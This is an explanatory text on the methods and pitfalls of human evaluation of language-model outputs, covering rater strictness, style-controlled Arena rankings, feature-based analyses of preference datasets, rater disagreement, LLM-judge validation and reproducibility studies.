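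Professionals vary in strictness. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the most lenient Chinese-to-English rater gave an average of 3.5 penalty points per segment and the harshest gave 6.3. That gap is more than three times the gap between the best and worst machine translation systems. The researchers had each rater mark all ten translations of the same documents, so a harsh rater would penalise every system.

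Raters who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about where the error is. If a text names Justin Trudeau as the Japanese prime minister, one rater might highlight "Japanese" and another "Justin Trudeau". Both have found the same error, but their marks don't overlap. This probably contributes to the low overlap between rounds of marking in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. It can also affect how models rank. When Dou and colleagues counted errors instead of the words they covered, the order of the models changed for redundancy, self-contradiction and jargon.

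Choosing how much weight to give each error reintroduces a judgment of overall quality. Suppose one translation has a single major error and another has four minor ones, each with a penalty of 1 point. If the penalty for a major error is 5 points, the second translation ranks higher because it has 4 penalty points to the first's 5. If the penalty is 3 points, the first ranks higher. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still distinguished the systems. They didn't measure how much each kind of error harms a reader, so a hospital and a publisher of novels might reasonably choose other weights.

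Error Span Annotation leaves this weighing to the rater, who chooses the overall score. Under Zouhar and colleagues' guidelines, translations that score 85 to 100 convey the full meaning and sound perfectly natural, while those that score 45 to 60 are noticeably inaccurate and often awkward. A translation that conveys everything in awkward prose fits the top band for meaning and the middle one for style. The rater has to choose one number, and a general impression can influence that choice just as it can on a simple rating form.

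## Can the reasons for a preference be recovered from the ratings afterwards?

A team can partly recover the reasons from its existing ratings by measuring how the texts differ, for instance in length or tone, and checking which differences correlate with winning. Raters have no extra questions to answer, so they can't blur several criteria together as they do on a form. But the method finds patterns across thousands of choices and can't identify the reason for any one of them, and the feature that correlates with winning may not be the one that raters liked.

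### Choosing the features in advance

In the older approach, researchers first decide which features might matter, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. They measure each one in every text and fit a regression, a formula that predicts the rating from all the features. Each feature gets a weight, which estimates how much the rating changes when that feature changes and the others in the formula stay the same.

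Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied this to PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its crowdworkers wrote a prompt, received responses from up to four language models, and rated each from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues measured 12 features in 29,347 responses. They compared only responses to the same prompt by the same person, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't distort the weights, and they allowed for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. These are some of the weights, in rating points for a difference of one standard deviation:

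| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repetitive text) | +1.6 |
| Phrases that express caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 |

The features left most of the variation in ratings unexplained. The model and the screen position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation among responses to the same prompt, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%. Later in each conversation, raters compared two responses from one model. The weights in the table correctly predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of those pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

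The choice of measure can also mislead. To represent "factual and informative", the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. This count was almost unrelated to how factual raters thought a response was, though they thought longer responses were more factual. A small weight on the count would therefore be very weak evidence about whether raters care about facts.

Most such regressions also assume that each extra unit of a feature has the same effect. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which relates preferences to the citations in answers to research questions, notes that people may like longer responses only up to a certain length. A straight line fitted to such data could give length a weight near zero even if length strongly affected people's preferences.

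### Separating formatting from length

Features of a text often occur together, and a careless analysis can then pick the wrong one as the reason for a preference. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of texts, where one text in each pair has headings and lists and the other is plain prose. The raters don't care about formatting, but they choose the longer text 65% of the time, and the formatted text is longer in 80% of the pairs.

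| Pairs | Number | Wins for the formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted text is longer | 800 | 520 (65%) |
| Formatted text is shorter | 200 | 70 (35%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 590 (59%) |

The top two rows show that the longer text wins 65% of the time whether or not it has the formatting. A regression that includes length and formatting makes the same comparison and gives formatting a weight of zero. A team that looked only at the bottom row would miss this and report that formatting wins 59% of the time.

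Without the 200 pairs in which the formatted text is shorter, no statistical method could tell the effect of formatting from the effect of length. A small study may have too few such pairs. The conference papers that Mei and colleagues read had a median of 170 items. In a study with 170 pairs, only about 34 would be of this kind, and a true win rate of 35% could easily be measured as 25% or 45%.

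The regression can also correct only for features that someone thought to include. If formatted texts were also more polite, and raters liked the politeness rather than the formatting, a regression on only length and formatting would still give formatting a positive weight.

### How Arena adjusts its rankings for style

The best-known use of this kind of regression is on the website Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Unlike crowdworkers, they are unpaid, but their votes raise the same problem.

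Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives every model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. In August 2024 the site's operators added style to the formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes:

P(left response wins) = σ(strength of left model − strength of right model + *γ* × style difference)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and larger numbers approaching 100%. Each style feature has its own weight *γ*, which shows how much that feature matters. For length, the style difference is the gap between the two lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as 0.02 between responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between responses of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights together, so a model that wins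 mainly by writing more gets a lower strength than it would if style were ignored.

LMSYS fitted the formula with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Real data show the same pattern as the invented case. Adding length to the formula reduced the weight on lists, originally 0.111, by nearly three quarters. If LMSYS scaled the features in the usual way, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise a model's chance of beating an equally strong one from 50% to about 56%.

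That changed the rankings. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate than the original. LMSYS called the analysis observational and gave an example of how it could go wrong. A response that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right. If voters prefer it because it's right, the formula may still attribute part of that preference to length, and the model loses credit for something it did well. The adjustment also assumes that length isn't part of the quality being measured, so a reader who wants thorough answers might prefer the original ranking.

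A later version, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), added tone and emojis. A language model classified each response on a scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses had a small advantage (0.029, against 0.238 for length) and emojis had almost none. Very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time, and one of LMArena's examples may explain why. Asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, a chatbot replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense. The classifier labelled this reply very negative, but it was correct, and voters may have rewarded it for that.

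Some corrections are easier to defend. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the site began correcting for two biases in votes that it collects during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. The side of the screen can't be part of a response's quality, so correcting for it removes nothing of value. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also describes a ranking that corrects for how long a response took to load, as well as for its length and formatting.

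The weights also change with the task, so a team can't simply reuse those from another study. In August 2025 Arena went back to the unadjusted method for its ranking of search tools, because style affected those votes differently. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial.

### Finding features without a list

Researchers who choose the features in advance will miss whatever they didn't think of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) instead uses a three-step method to find the features in the data.

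The first step is to find ways in which the two responses in a pair tend to differ. The researchers use a language model to turn each response into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then subtract one embedding from the other. The resulting list contains information about how the responses differ, but in a form that people can't interpret.

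To make it readable, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that converts its input into a set of feature values and then tries to rebuild the input from them. "Sparse" means that most of the values must be zero. Here, about four of the 32 features are nonzero for a typical pair, so the network can succeed only if each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs. The sign of a value shows which response has more of the feature. If a feature stands for bulleted lists, a positive value means that response A has more of them, a negative value means that B does, and zero means that the pair doesn't differ in this way.

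The second step puts the features into words. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times with different pairs, producing five descriptions. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits each description better. The researchers keep the description for which these judgments correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance.

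On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass the test. It is fairly easy to pass, because with 300 pairs a correlation of roughly 0.18 is enough. The average correlation was 0.33, so many of the descriptions only loosely summarize what the network detected. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a description. Still, simpler ways of splitting up the embeddings did worse, with the best leaving about 13 usable features.

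The third step brings in the raters' choices. For each feature *j*, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(*α* + *βⱼzⱼ* + *γℓ*)

Here *zⱼ* is the feature's value for the pair, *ℓ* is the difference in word count, and *α* is a constant. The weight *βⱼ* measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length. In one dataset, the feature for prose instead of lists has an average weight of −0.37. If two responses were otherwise evenly matched, an increase of one standard deviation in this feature would lower A's chance of winning from 50% to about 41%.

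Each of these regressions contains only one feature and length, so other features can still distort the result. Refusals, for example, rarely have headings or lists. If voters like formatting, part of the apparent penalty for refusing could be a penalty for plain text. Movva and colleagues also put the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into joint regressions, where 47 of the 50 still predicted the choices. Most of these features therefore add some predictive information that the others don't, though the sizes of their separate effects remain uncertain.

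### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps don't use the raters' choices. They show what the dataset can measure, which Movva and colleagues distinguish from the preferences its raters express. If both responses in every pair are polite, the choices can't show whether raters value politeness.

Raters for PRISM and for a newer dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to talk to a chatbot about their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style and in whether the model was willing to discuss topics such as abortion. Community Alignment used a single model and told it to write four responses reflecting diverse values. Those responses differed in substance, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of attitude. PRISM's raters may have had views on such differences too, but they had little opportunity to express them.

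The invented team with its two summarisers faces the same limit. If A and B both get nearly every fact right, the team can't tell from the ratings how much raters care about accuracy, just as the rarest errors got no weight in Hosking and colleagues' regression. The team could spot this problem before paying any raters by checking how the summaries differ.

### How well the features predict choices

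Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model, which developers train in RLHF to predict raters' choices. It is a black box that predicts these choices without showing the reasons for them. The researchers used the AUC, which is the probability that a model rates response A's chances higher in a random pair where raters chose A than in a random pair where they chose B. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

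The features reached an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Averaged over the datasets, the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This is a good result for a handful of readable features per pair, but the average hides large differences:

| Dataset | Features | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 |
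| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data for training a helpful and harmless assistant) | 0.587 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 |
| Reddit (comments ranked by upvotes) | 0.717 | 0.833 |

The features predict preferences almost as well as the black box on Arena, but they miss most of what is predictable on HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the method ignores the prompt, so it can't measure whether a response suits the request. Giving an embedding-based predictor information about how response and prompt fit together raised its AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

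The reward model, with a score of 0.766, also fails to predict many choices. Nobody can tell from this score how many of those choices had good reasons that the model missed and how many were careless clicks, so it isn't an upper limit on how well choices can be predicted.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Some of the strongest preferences conflict between datasets. On Arena, a response that refuses the request wins 31 percentage points less often than one that doesn't, controlling for length, which was the largest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues read examples and found that the refusals were often appropriate, while the winning response contained unsafe material. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, responses that go along with violent or illegal requests win 14 points less often.

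The raters' different roles may explain much of this. Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own requests, so they are unlikely to reward a refusal. HH-RLHF's raters were working on a project to build a harmless assistant.

The datasets also differ in which tone raters preferred. To compare them directly, the researchers had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Arena, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature they compared. Training a model on several datasets together may therefore teach it contradictory preferences. Readers can also learn little from a claim like "people prefer informal answers" unless they know which people it describes and what those people were asked to do.

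Even within one dataset, some raters can have the opposite preference to the average. Raters in the Community Alignment dataset generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

A feature can also have a misleading name. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so the raters were apparently penalising irrelevance. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise the topic itself, even when a user asks about it.

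Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of acting on a feature. They took the 1,000 Arena pairs with the strongest contrast between a refusal and an unsafe response, and reversed the voters' choices. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe response in only 8.9% of cases on a standard safety test, where guessing would get 25%. Training on the altered votes raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills. The same change moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points in an Arena-style ranking. These pairs evidently have a large effect on anything built on the votes. But the voters probably did prefer the responses they chose, so reversing their choices reflects the researchers' decision that this preference shouldn't count, rather than a neutral correction of errors.

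### What the method can't see

The features describe style and topic much better than they describe truth. Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, because they expected correctness to dominate the choices there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Two summaries that differ only in a date, 1987 in one and 1978 in the other, would have nearly the same embedding, so they would barely differ on any feature.

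This is a serious gap for the invented team. If system A won because it made fewer factual errors, the method would probably miss the cause and might instead identify a harmless feature of A's summaries, such as shorter sentences, that happens to correlate with its wins. To include accuracy in a regression, the team would first have to check the facts in each summary, which is the expensive work it hoped to avoid.

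The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers could draw 10,000 pairs from each dataset for a single comparison. An evaluation with 200 summaries is far too small to train a network that finds its own features. The team could still test one or two features it named in advance.

### Do raters know their own reasons?

Asking raters why they chose a response seems simpler than inferring their reasons from the ratings. Community Alignment includes written explanations for some choices, and Movva and colleagues used 5,000 of them to check their features. They had GPT-5 judge whether each explanation matched any of the roughly four features active for that pair of responses. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

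GPT-5 judged that 33.3% of the explanations matched features on which the two responses hardly differed, which suggests that it was generous. The gap of 27 points is good evidence that the features correspond to differences people notice, but weaker evidence that these differences decided the choice. Raters explaining a choice naturally describe the response they chose, so they will tend to mention something that sets it apart, whether or not that was why they chose it.

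Raters' explanations of their preferences may be unreliable. As Chen and colleagues recount, Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments and often report a plausible theory instead. One rater in Community Alignment praised a response for making clear that the design program Sketch is made for iOS, but the response said macOS. The rater may well have liked how clear the response seemed, but clear information can't have been the whole reason if they came away with the wrong fact.

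After each conversation in PRISM, raters scored their chosen response on seven qualities, such as how factual it was, and then scored how much each quality had influenced their choice. The influence scores were much more strongly associated with the quality scores (a standardised association of 0.55) than with measured features of the text (0.03 for the feature meant to match the quality, and 0.05 for length).

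A rater who says "I chose it because it was factual" probably did find the text factual, but the explanation doesn't show whether that impression came from the facts, the length or, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a confident tone. This evidence is limited because raters answered both questions after choosing and may have adjusted their answers to fit the choice. The measured features were also crude, so they could have missed a stronger link to the text.

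Raters' comments were more informative when they were about something concrete. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The priorities they had stated at the start, such as how much they valued creativity relative to safety, didn't predict how much weight they gave length. If a team suspects that length is swaying its raters, it may learn more by asking them "Was this too long?" than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

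Even so, a few ratings are not enough to work out an individual's reasons. PRISM's participants had a median of six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

### Writing preferences out as rules

Other researchers skip the embeddings and ask a language model to propose the reasons. In Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, the model reads individual pairs of responses and the raters' choices, then suggests principles that could explain those choices. The method groups similar principles, tests how well they fit the choices, and produces a short list of rules. Feedback Forensics, a toolkit from some of the same researchers, has a language model judge which response in a pair shows more of a given trait.

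A rule such as "prefer the response that answers directly" is easier to read than a set of weights, and a developer could give it to an LLM judge as an instruction. But a language model that sees which response won can nearly always think of a plausible reason, just as people can, so it is essential to test the rule on other pairs.

Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from their own method with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering with specifics, and they missed Arena voters' preferences for formatting and for unsafe responses. However, the developers of one method ran the comparison, and counting significant features favors a method that splits preferences finely.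 The principles did better on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, when the same regression included both sets. Each method found preferences that the other had missed, so a team could reasonably use both.

### From correlation to cause

All of these methods find features that accompany a choice, but Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause it. A reward model will learn to favour headings if headings accompany winning responses, whatever the raters were thinking. But a developer who wants to know whether adding headings would please people needs evidence about whether headings caused the raters' choices.

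Changing one feature while holding the others fixed would settle the question. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) did this with language models choosing between numbers or between first names. A regression on the models' choices gave each feature a weight. The researchers then built pairs that differed in one feature and were as similar as possible in the others. For numbers, the predicted win rates correlated with the real ones at 0.94 and were off by about five percentage points on average. For names, the correlation was 0.88 and the average error about eight points. Being a multiple of ten, for example, raised a number's win rate from 50% to more than 80%.

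A regression on existing choices can therefore come close to the causes, at least when the researchers have a fairly complete list of features. That list is much easier to make for a number than for a paragraph. Anyone who turns a paragraph into a bulleted list will probably also shorten it and cut the words that connect its points, so raters who prefer the list may be responding to any of those changes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting with its voters. Such a trial would need several versions of each response, including a longer one without formatting and a formatted one of the original length, and someone would have to check that they all made the same claims.

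## What does it mean when raters, or repeated studies, disagree?

Disagreement can mean that someone was careless, that people understood the question differently, or that they want different things from a text. Suppose ten people judge whether a summary of an article about a new drug is helpful. Six say yes and four say no. One of the four clicked without reading. Two thought a helpful summary had to cover every main point, while everyone else thought it only had to help people decide whether to read the article. The fourth, a nurse, understood the question as the majority did but needs to know the dose to decide, and the summary leaves it out.

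The team should discard the careless answer, reword the question for the two who misunderstood it, and keep the nurse's answer. Someone who knows only that the vote was six to four can't tell which of these to do.

A few extra questions help to separate the causes of disagreement. The team can show raters some texts twice, because a person who clicks at random will often contradict their own earlier answer. It can then explain the question and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, the original wording was probably unclear. If it remains among people who answer consistently and can explain the question correctly, they probably have different needs or tastes.

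None of these tests is foolproof. A rater who always clicks "yes" is consistent, and a careful rater may change their mind about a borderline text, as one of the teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study often did. Whether a disagreement counts as one of wording or of needs also depends on what the team wants to know. If the team had asked whether the summary would help a member of the public, the nurse's answer would have come from misreading the question.

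### How much agreement is enough?

Some researchers won't use ratings unless agreement is high. This is reasonable for questions with a checkable answer. If one rater thinks that a date in the summary matches the article and another thinks it doesn't, one of them is wrong. Agreement also matters to anyone who acts on single ratings, for instance by deleting every text that a rater calls toxic. If raters often disagree, whether a text is deleted will often depend on who rated it.

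One argument against demanding high agreement is that most agreement coefficients count a difference in strictness as disagreement. If one rater scores four summaries 5, 4, 3 and 2 and another scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, they never give the same score, but their scores correlate perfectly. Amidei, Piwek and Willis argued in *Agreement is overrated* (2019) for using correlation to assess reliability, and Dhar and colleagues list combining agreement with correlation among the proposals for strengthening human evaluation.

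Raters' individual quirks can also cancel out. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports agreement of only 0.22 between raters who scored the coherence of summaries on a 7-point scale, but it estimates the match between two independent runs of the study at 0.96. The figures for repetition were 0.27 and 0.95. A team could reasonably use such ratings to rank systems, but not to decide whether one particular summary is coherent, because that would depend on a few people who barely agree.

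A more basic objection is that a single correct answer may not exist. Researchers who take this view, sometimes called perspectivists, keep every rater's answer instead of replacing the set with a majority vote. They would record that 60% of raters found the drug summary helpful, rather than just labeling it "helpful". This preserves the nurse's opinion, but also the careless click and the two misreadings, so the team still has to look for those. It also takes more raters, because with the usual three per item, the recorded share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

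It is reasonable to require high agreement when raters check facts, but not when they report their tastes. Requiring it for tastes can even do harm, because the easiest way to raise agreement is to drop the raters who disagree.

### Raters who find two answers reasonable

Raters can also disagree because the form makes them choose one answer when they think several are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Several answers may seem reasonable because the text lacks the context needed to interpret it, or because a word such as "toxic" is too vague.

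The full model, which also appears in an earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes how people's opinions turn into the answers that researchers see:

observed choices = F(Eθ*)

- **θ\*** describes the answers that raters find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, it gives the share of raters who would accept only Yes, only No, or both if they answered carefully.
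- **E** describes errors. It gives the probability that a rater with one of these opinions reports another by mistake, for example because they missed a sentence.
- **F** describes how people choose when they have to pick one answer. Someone who accepts only Yes will pick Yes, but someone who accepts both could pick either.

Suppose nobody makes errors, so E changes nothing. The question is whether a comment is toxic. Of the raters, 40% would accept only No, 20% only Yes, and 40% both. The result depends on what the people who accept both answers do:

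| Answers that raters accept | Share of raters | Yes votes if three quarters of "both" pick Yes | Yes votes if one quarter of "both" pick Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only No | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Only Yes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 30% |

In both cases, 60% of raters find Yes reasonable. A researcher who sees only the votes would report that 50% or 30% of people consider the comment toxic, depending on the column, even though the raters' opinions are the same in both.

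The researcher can't work backwards from the vote to people's opinions either. A vote of 50% could also come from a population in which half accept only Yes, half accept only No, and nobody is torn. Infinitely many combinations of opinions produce the same vote, so collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help.

In this model, carelessness is part of E. Different readings and different needs are both part of θ*, so we can't tell from the model whether the people who accept only No misunderstood "toxic" or have a higher tolerance for insults. The model also assumes that the same E and F apply to every rater of a given item, which is doubtful if some people answer No whenever they are unsure while others answer Yes to be safe.

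### Choosing the wrong LLM judge

The way people break ties matters when a team compares LLM judges with human ratings, because a language model may break them differently. Take the same comment and suppose that only a quarter of the people who accept both answers pick Yes. The team is considering two judges, and asks each of them the question many times to see how its answers vary:

| | Only No | Only Yes | Both | Picks Yes when forced to choose | Accepts Yes |
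|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge X | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge Y | 70% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge Y matches the human vote exactly, so the team would choose it. But Judge X has the same distribution of opinions as the people and differs only in how it breaks ties. If a website removes comments that at least half of readers could reasonably call toxic, it should remove this one, and it would do so only if it used Judge X.

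Guerdan and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial language models as judges. The tasks covered qualities such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They chose judges by the usual measures of agreement with people, then tested how well those judges decided which texts to block or estimated how many texts had a given property. These judges performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the researchers' own method.

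Models differed a lot in how they broke ties. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that a judge that picked the negative answer on the fluency of a summary would also accept the positive one with a probability of 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. On that task, one standard measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. These models are now old, but newer models must still break ties when they have to pick one answer.

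The datasets used in the experiments recorded only the answer each person picked, not the others they would have accepted. The researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted more than one answer, and tried a range of values. When they assumed this was rare, the best ordinary measure did nearly as well as the new method. The size of the problem in practice therefore depends on how often raters would accept more than one answer, which most rating forms don't record.

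The proposed remedy is to let raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, then compare how often people and the judge accept each answer. In the example, people accept Yes 60% of the time and No 80%. Judge X matches these rates, while Judge Y accepts Yes 30% of the time and No 70%, so Judge X correctly scores better.

A team that already has ordinary ratings can keep them, ask people to answer about 100 items both ways, estimate F from those answers, and apply the estimate to the rest. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having full data. A cheaper option is to add an answer such as "Maybe" and tell raters exactly when to use it. Ticking several answers may take more thought, which would raise the cost. It also lets hurried workers tick every box, and a check for rejected reasonable answers would never catch them.

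### What an average hides

The invented team's averages, 4.1 for system A and 3.8 for system B, are compatible with two groups of readers who want opposite things. Suppose A writes short summaries and B writes detailed ones:

| Readers | Share of raters | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer short summaries | 70% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Prefer detail | 30% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Average | | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Most people in this table much prefer A and the rest much prefer B, so nobody thinks that A is slightly better. The winner also depends on whom the team happened to recruit. With equal numbers of both kinds of reader, A would average 3.5 and B 4.0. A newspaper for specialists should probably choose B, while a website that could offer both versions would do better than with either alone. The team can discover these two groups of readers only if it looks at each person's ratings separately and each person has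 rated enough texts to show a consistent taste.

Average ratings can mislead even when raters share the same tastes. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) analyzes scale ratings using utility theory, the branch of economics that deals with preferences. It treats each rating as an estimate of how much a reader values a text, and shows that turning these values into whole numbers can reverse a preference.

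Suppose a reader's true opinion of a text can be any number from 0 to 5, and the reader rounds it up to give a rating. The reader's true opinion of every summary from system A is exactly 3.0, so they all get a 3. For system B, it is 2.1 for half the summaries, which get a 3, and 3.1 for the other half, which get a 4. A's true average is 3.0 and B's is 2.6, but A's average rating is 3.0 and B's is 3.5. Under these assumptions, the ratings can reverse the true order of two systems only when their true averages differ by less than one point. Many published differences, including the invented team's 0.3, are smaller than that.

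This example assumes that the reader sees every step on the scale as equally large, which may not be true either. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason.

Raters may also use different parts of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a cautious rater might give A 55 and B 45, while a bolder one gives A 20 and B 80. The averages are 37.5 for A and 62.5 for B, so the bolder rater decides the result, even though both may feel equally strongly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, building on work by Boutilier, show that such ratings can safely be combined if all raters agree on which texts are best and worst and give those texts the same scores. That might be possible in translation, where researchers can show every rater a correct and an incorrect version, but it isn't possible for stories, because there are too many ways for a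 story to be good.

An alternative is to ask raters about the systems directly. After reading several texts from each system, raters estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that one writes better than the other. Researchers then average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%.

To compare the methods, 90 crowdworkers each read stories for five prompts, written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. The researchers expected workers to prefer each larger model's stories to those of the next smaller one, to prefer people's stories to the smallest model's, and to have no preference between people's stories and the largest model's. The new method confirmed all five expectations, while 5-point ratings confirmed only two.

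The difference is smaller than it sounds. The 5-point ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the three gaps between them weren't statistically significant. The expectation about the largest model came from Clark and colleagues' guessing task, which didn't test whether workers preferred one text to another.

Asking for a percentage doesn't reveal opposing groups either. If the readers who like short summaries gave A a 90% chance of being better and the others gave it 10%, the average would be 66%, which looks like widespread mild approval. The method also doesn't measure how much better one system is. It does let each rater decide how much a disastrous text should count against a usually good system, which averaging would otherwise determine.

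### Rerunning published evaluations

Repeating a study with new raters is a harder test than measuring disagreement within one study, and few evaluations have been repeated this way. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to repeat a balanced set of published human evaluations in several laboratories.

The researchers began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They excluded unsuitable ones, such as those that needed medical specialists or would have required paying raters over $2,000, which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these gave enough public information to repeat the study, and 59 didn't make clear how many people had taken part. The researchers therefore wrote to all 116 teams. They got replies about 39% of the papers, but enough information to continue with only 20. The most common explanation was that the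 person responsible, usually a graduate student, had moved on and nobody had kept the files.

The researchers found flaws in five of the six experiments they chose to repeat, and kept finding more as they worked. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, a later paper by Thomson, Reiter and Belz, reports flaws in every experiment selected for repetition. In some cases the original researchers had loaded the wrong texts into the rating form, excluded participants without a rule, or published incorrect numbers.

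Belz and colleagues planned to copy each experiment exactly, but concluded that this was usually impossible and sometimes pointless, since a copy of a flawed experiment would repeat the flaw. They decided instead to correct and standardise the experiments, then run each one in two laboratories.

Results from this project appear in ReproNLP, a yearly exercise in repeating evaluations. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report on eight new repeats of six experiments. For five of these experiments, the table shows how many pairs of systems came out in the same order as before:

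| What raters judged | Raters in the original | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Errors in definitions of scientific terms | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a restyled sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries of long documents | 2 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |

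Repeating the study of informativeness, in which raters picked the best and worst of four summaries, gave almost the same results as the original. No other human evaluation in ReproNLP's history had been reproduced so closely. Repeating the study of readability produced the same ranking, but all three sets of texts scored 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a 5-point scale. Anyone who had relied on the original average of 4.7 as an absolute measure of quality would therefore have been too optimistic.

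The results for definitions of scientific terms are more worrying, because they changed when the study was repeated even though raters could look up the facts. Originally, both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions and in 67% of another's. In the repeat, these figures were 57% and 54%. If a definition counts as faulty when at least one rater objects, all three systems had an error rate of 78% in the repeat. With only two raters, a change in how strict one of them is can erase the whole difference between systems.

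In the study of restyled sentences, a system that only paraphrased fell from first place, with 90 points out of 100, to last, with 46. The study's other changes in ranking mean less because four of the remaining five systems had originally scored within two points of one another, so small shifts were enough to reorder them. The contradiction over long summaries is also weak, because the repeat that reversed the original result produced average ranks of 1.49 and 1.46, nearly a tie.

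When two repeats of a study conflict, Belz and colleagues now check which one LLM judges agree with. They assume that a result is more likely to be right if various models, the original study and one repeat all support it, though they stress that the other repeat may have recruited unusual people. This check gives a useful hint, but researchers use human ratings to decide whether LLM judges can be trusted, so using the judges to decide which human ratings to trust risks being circular.

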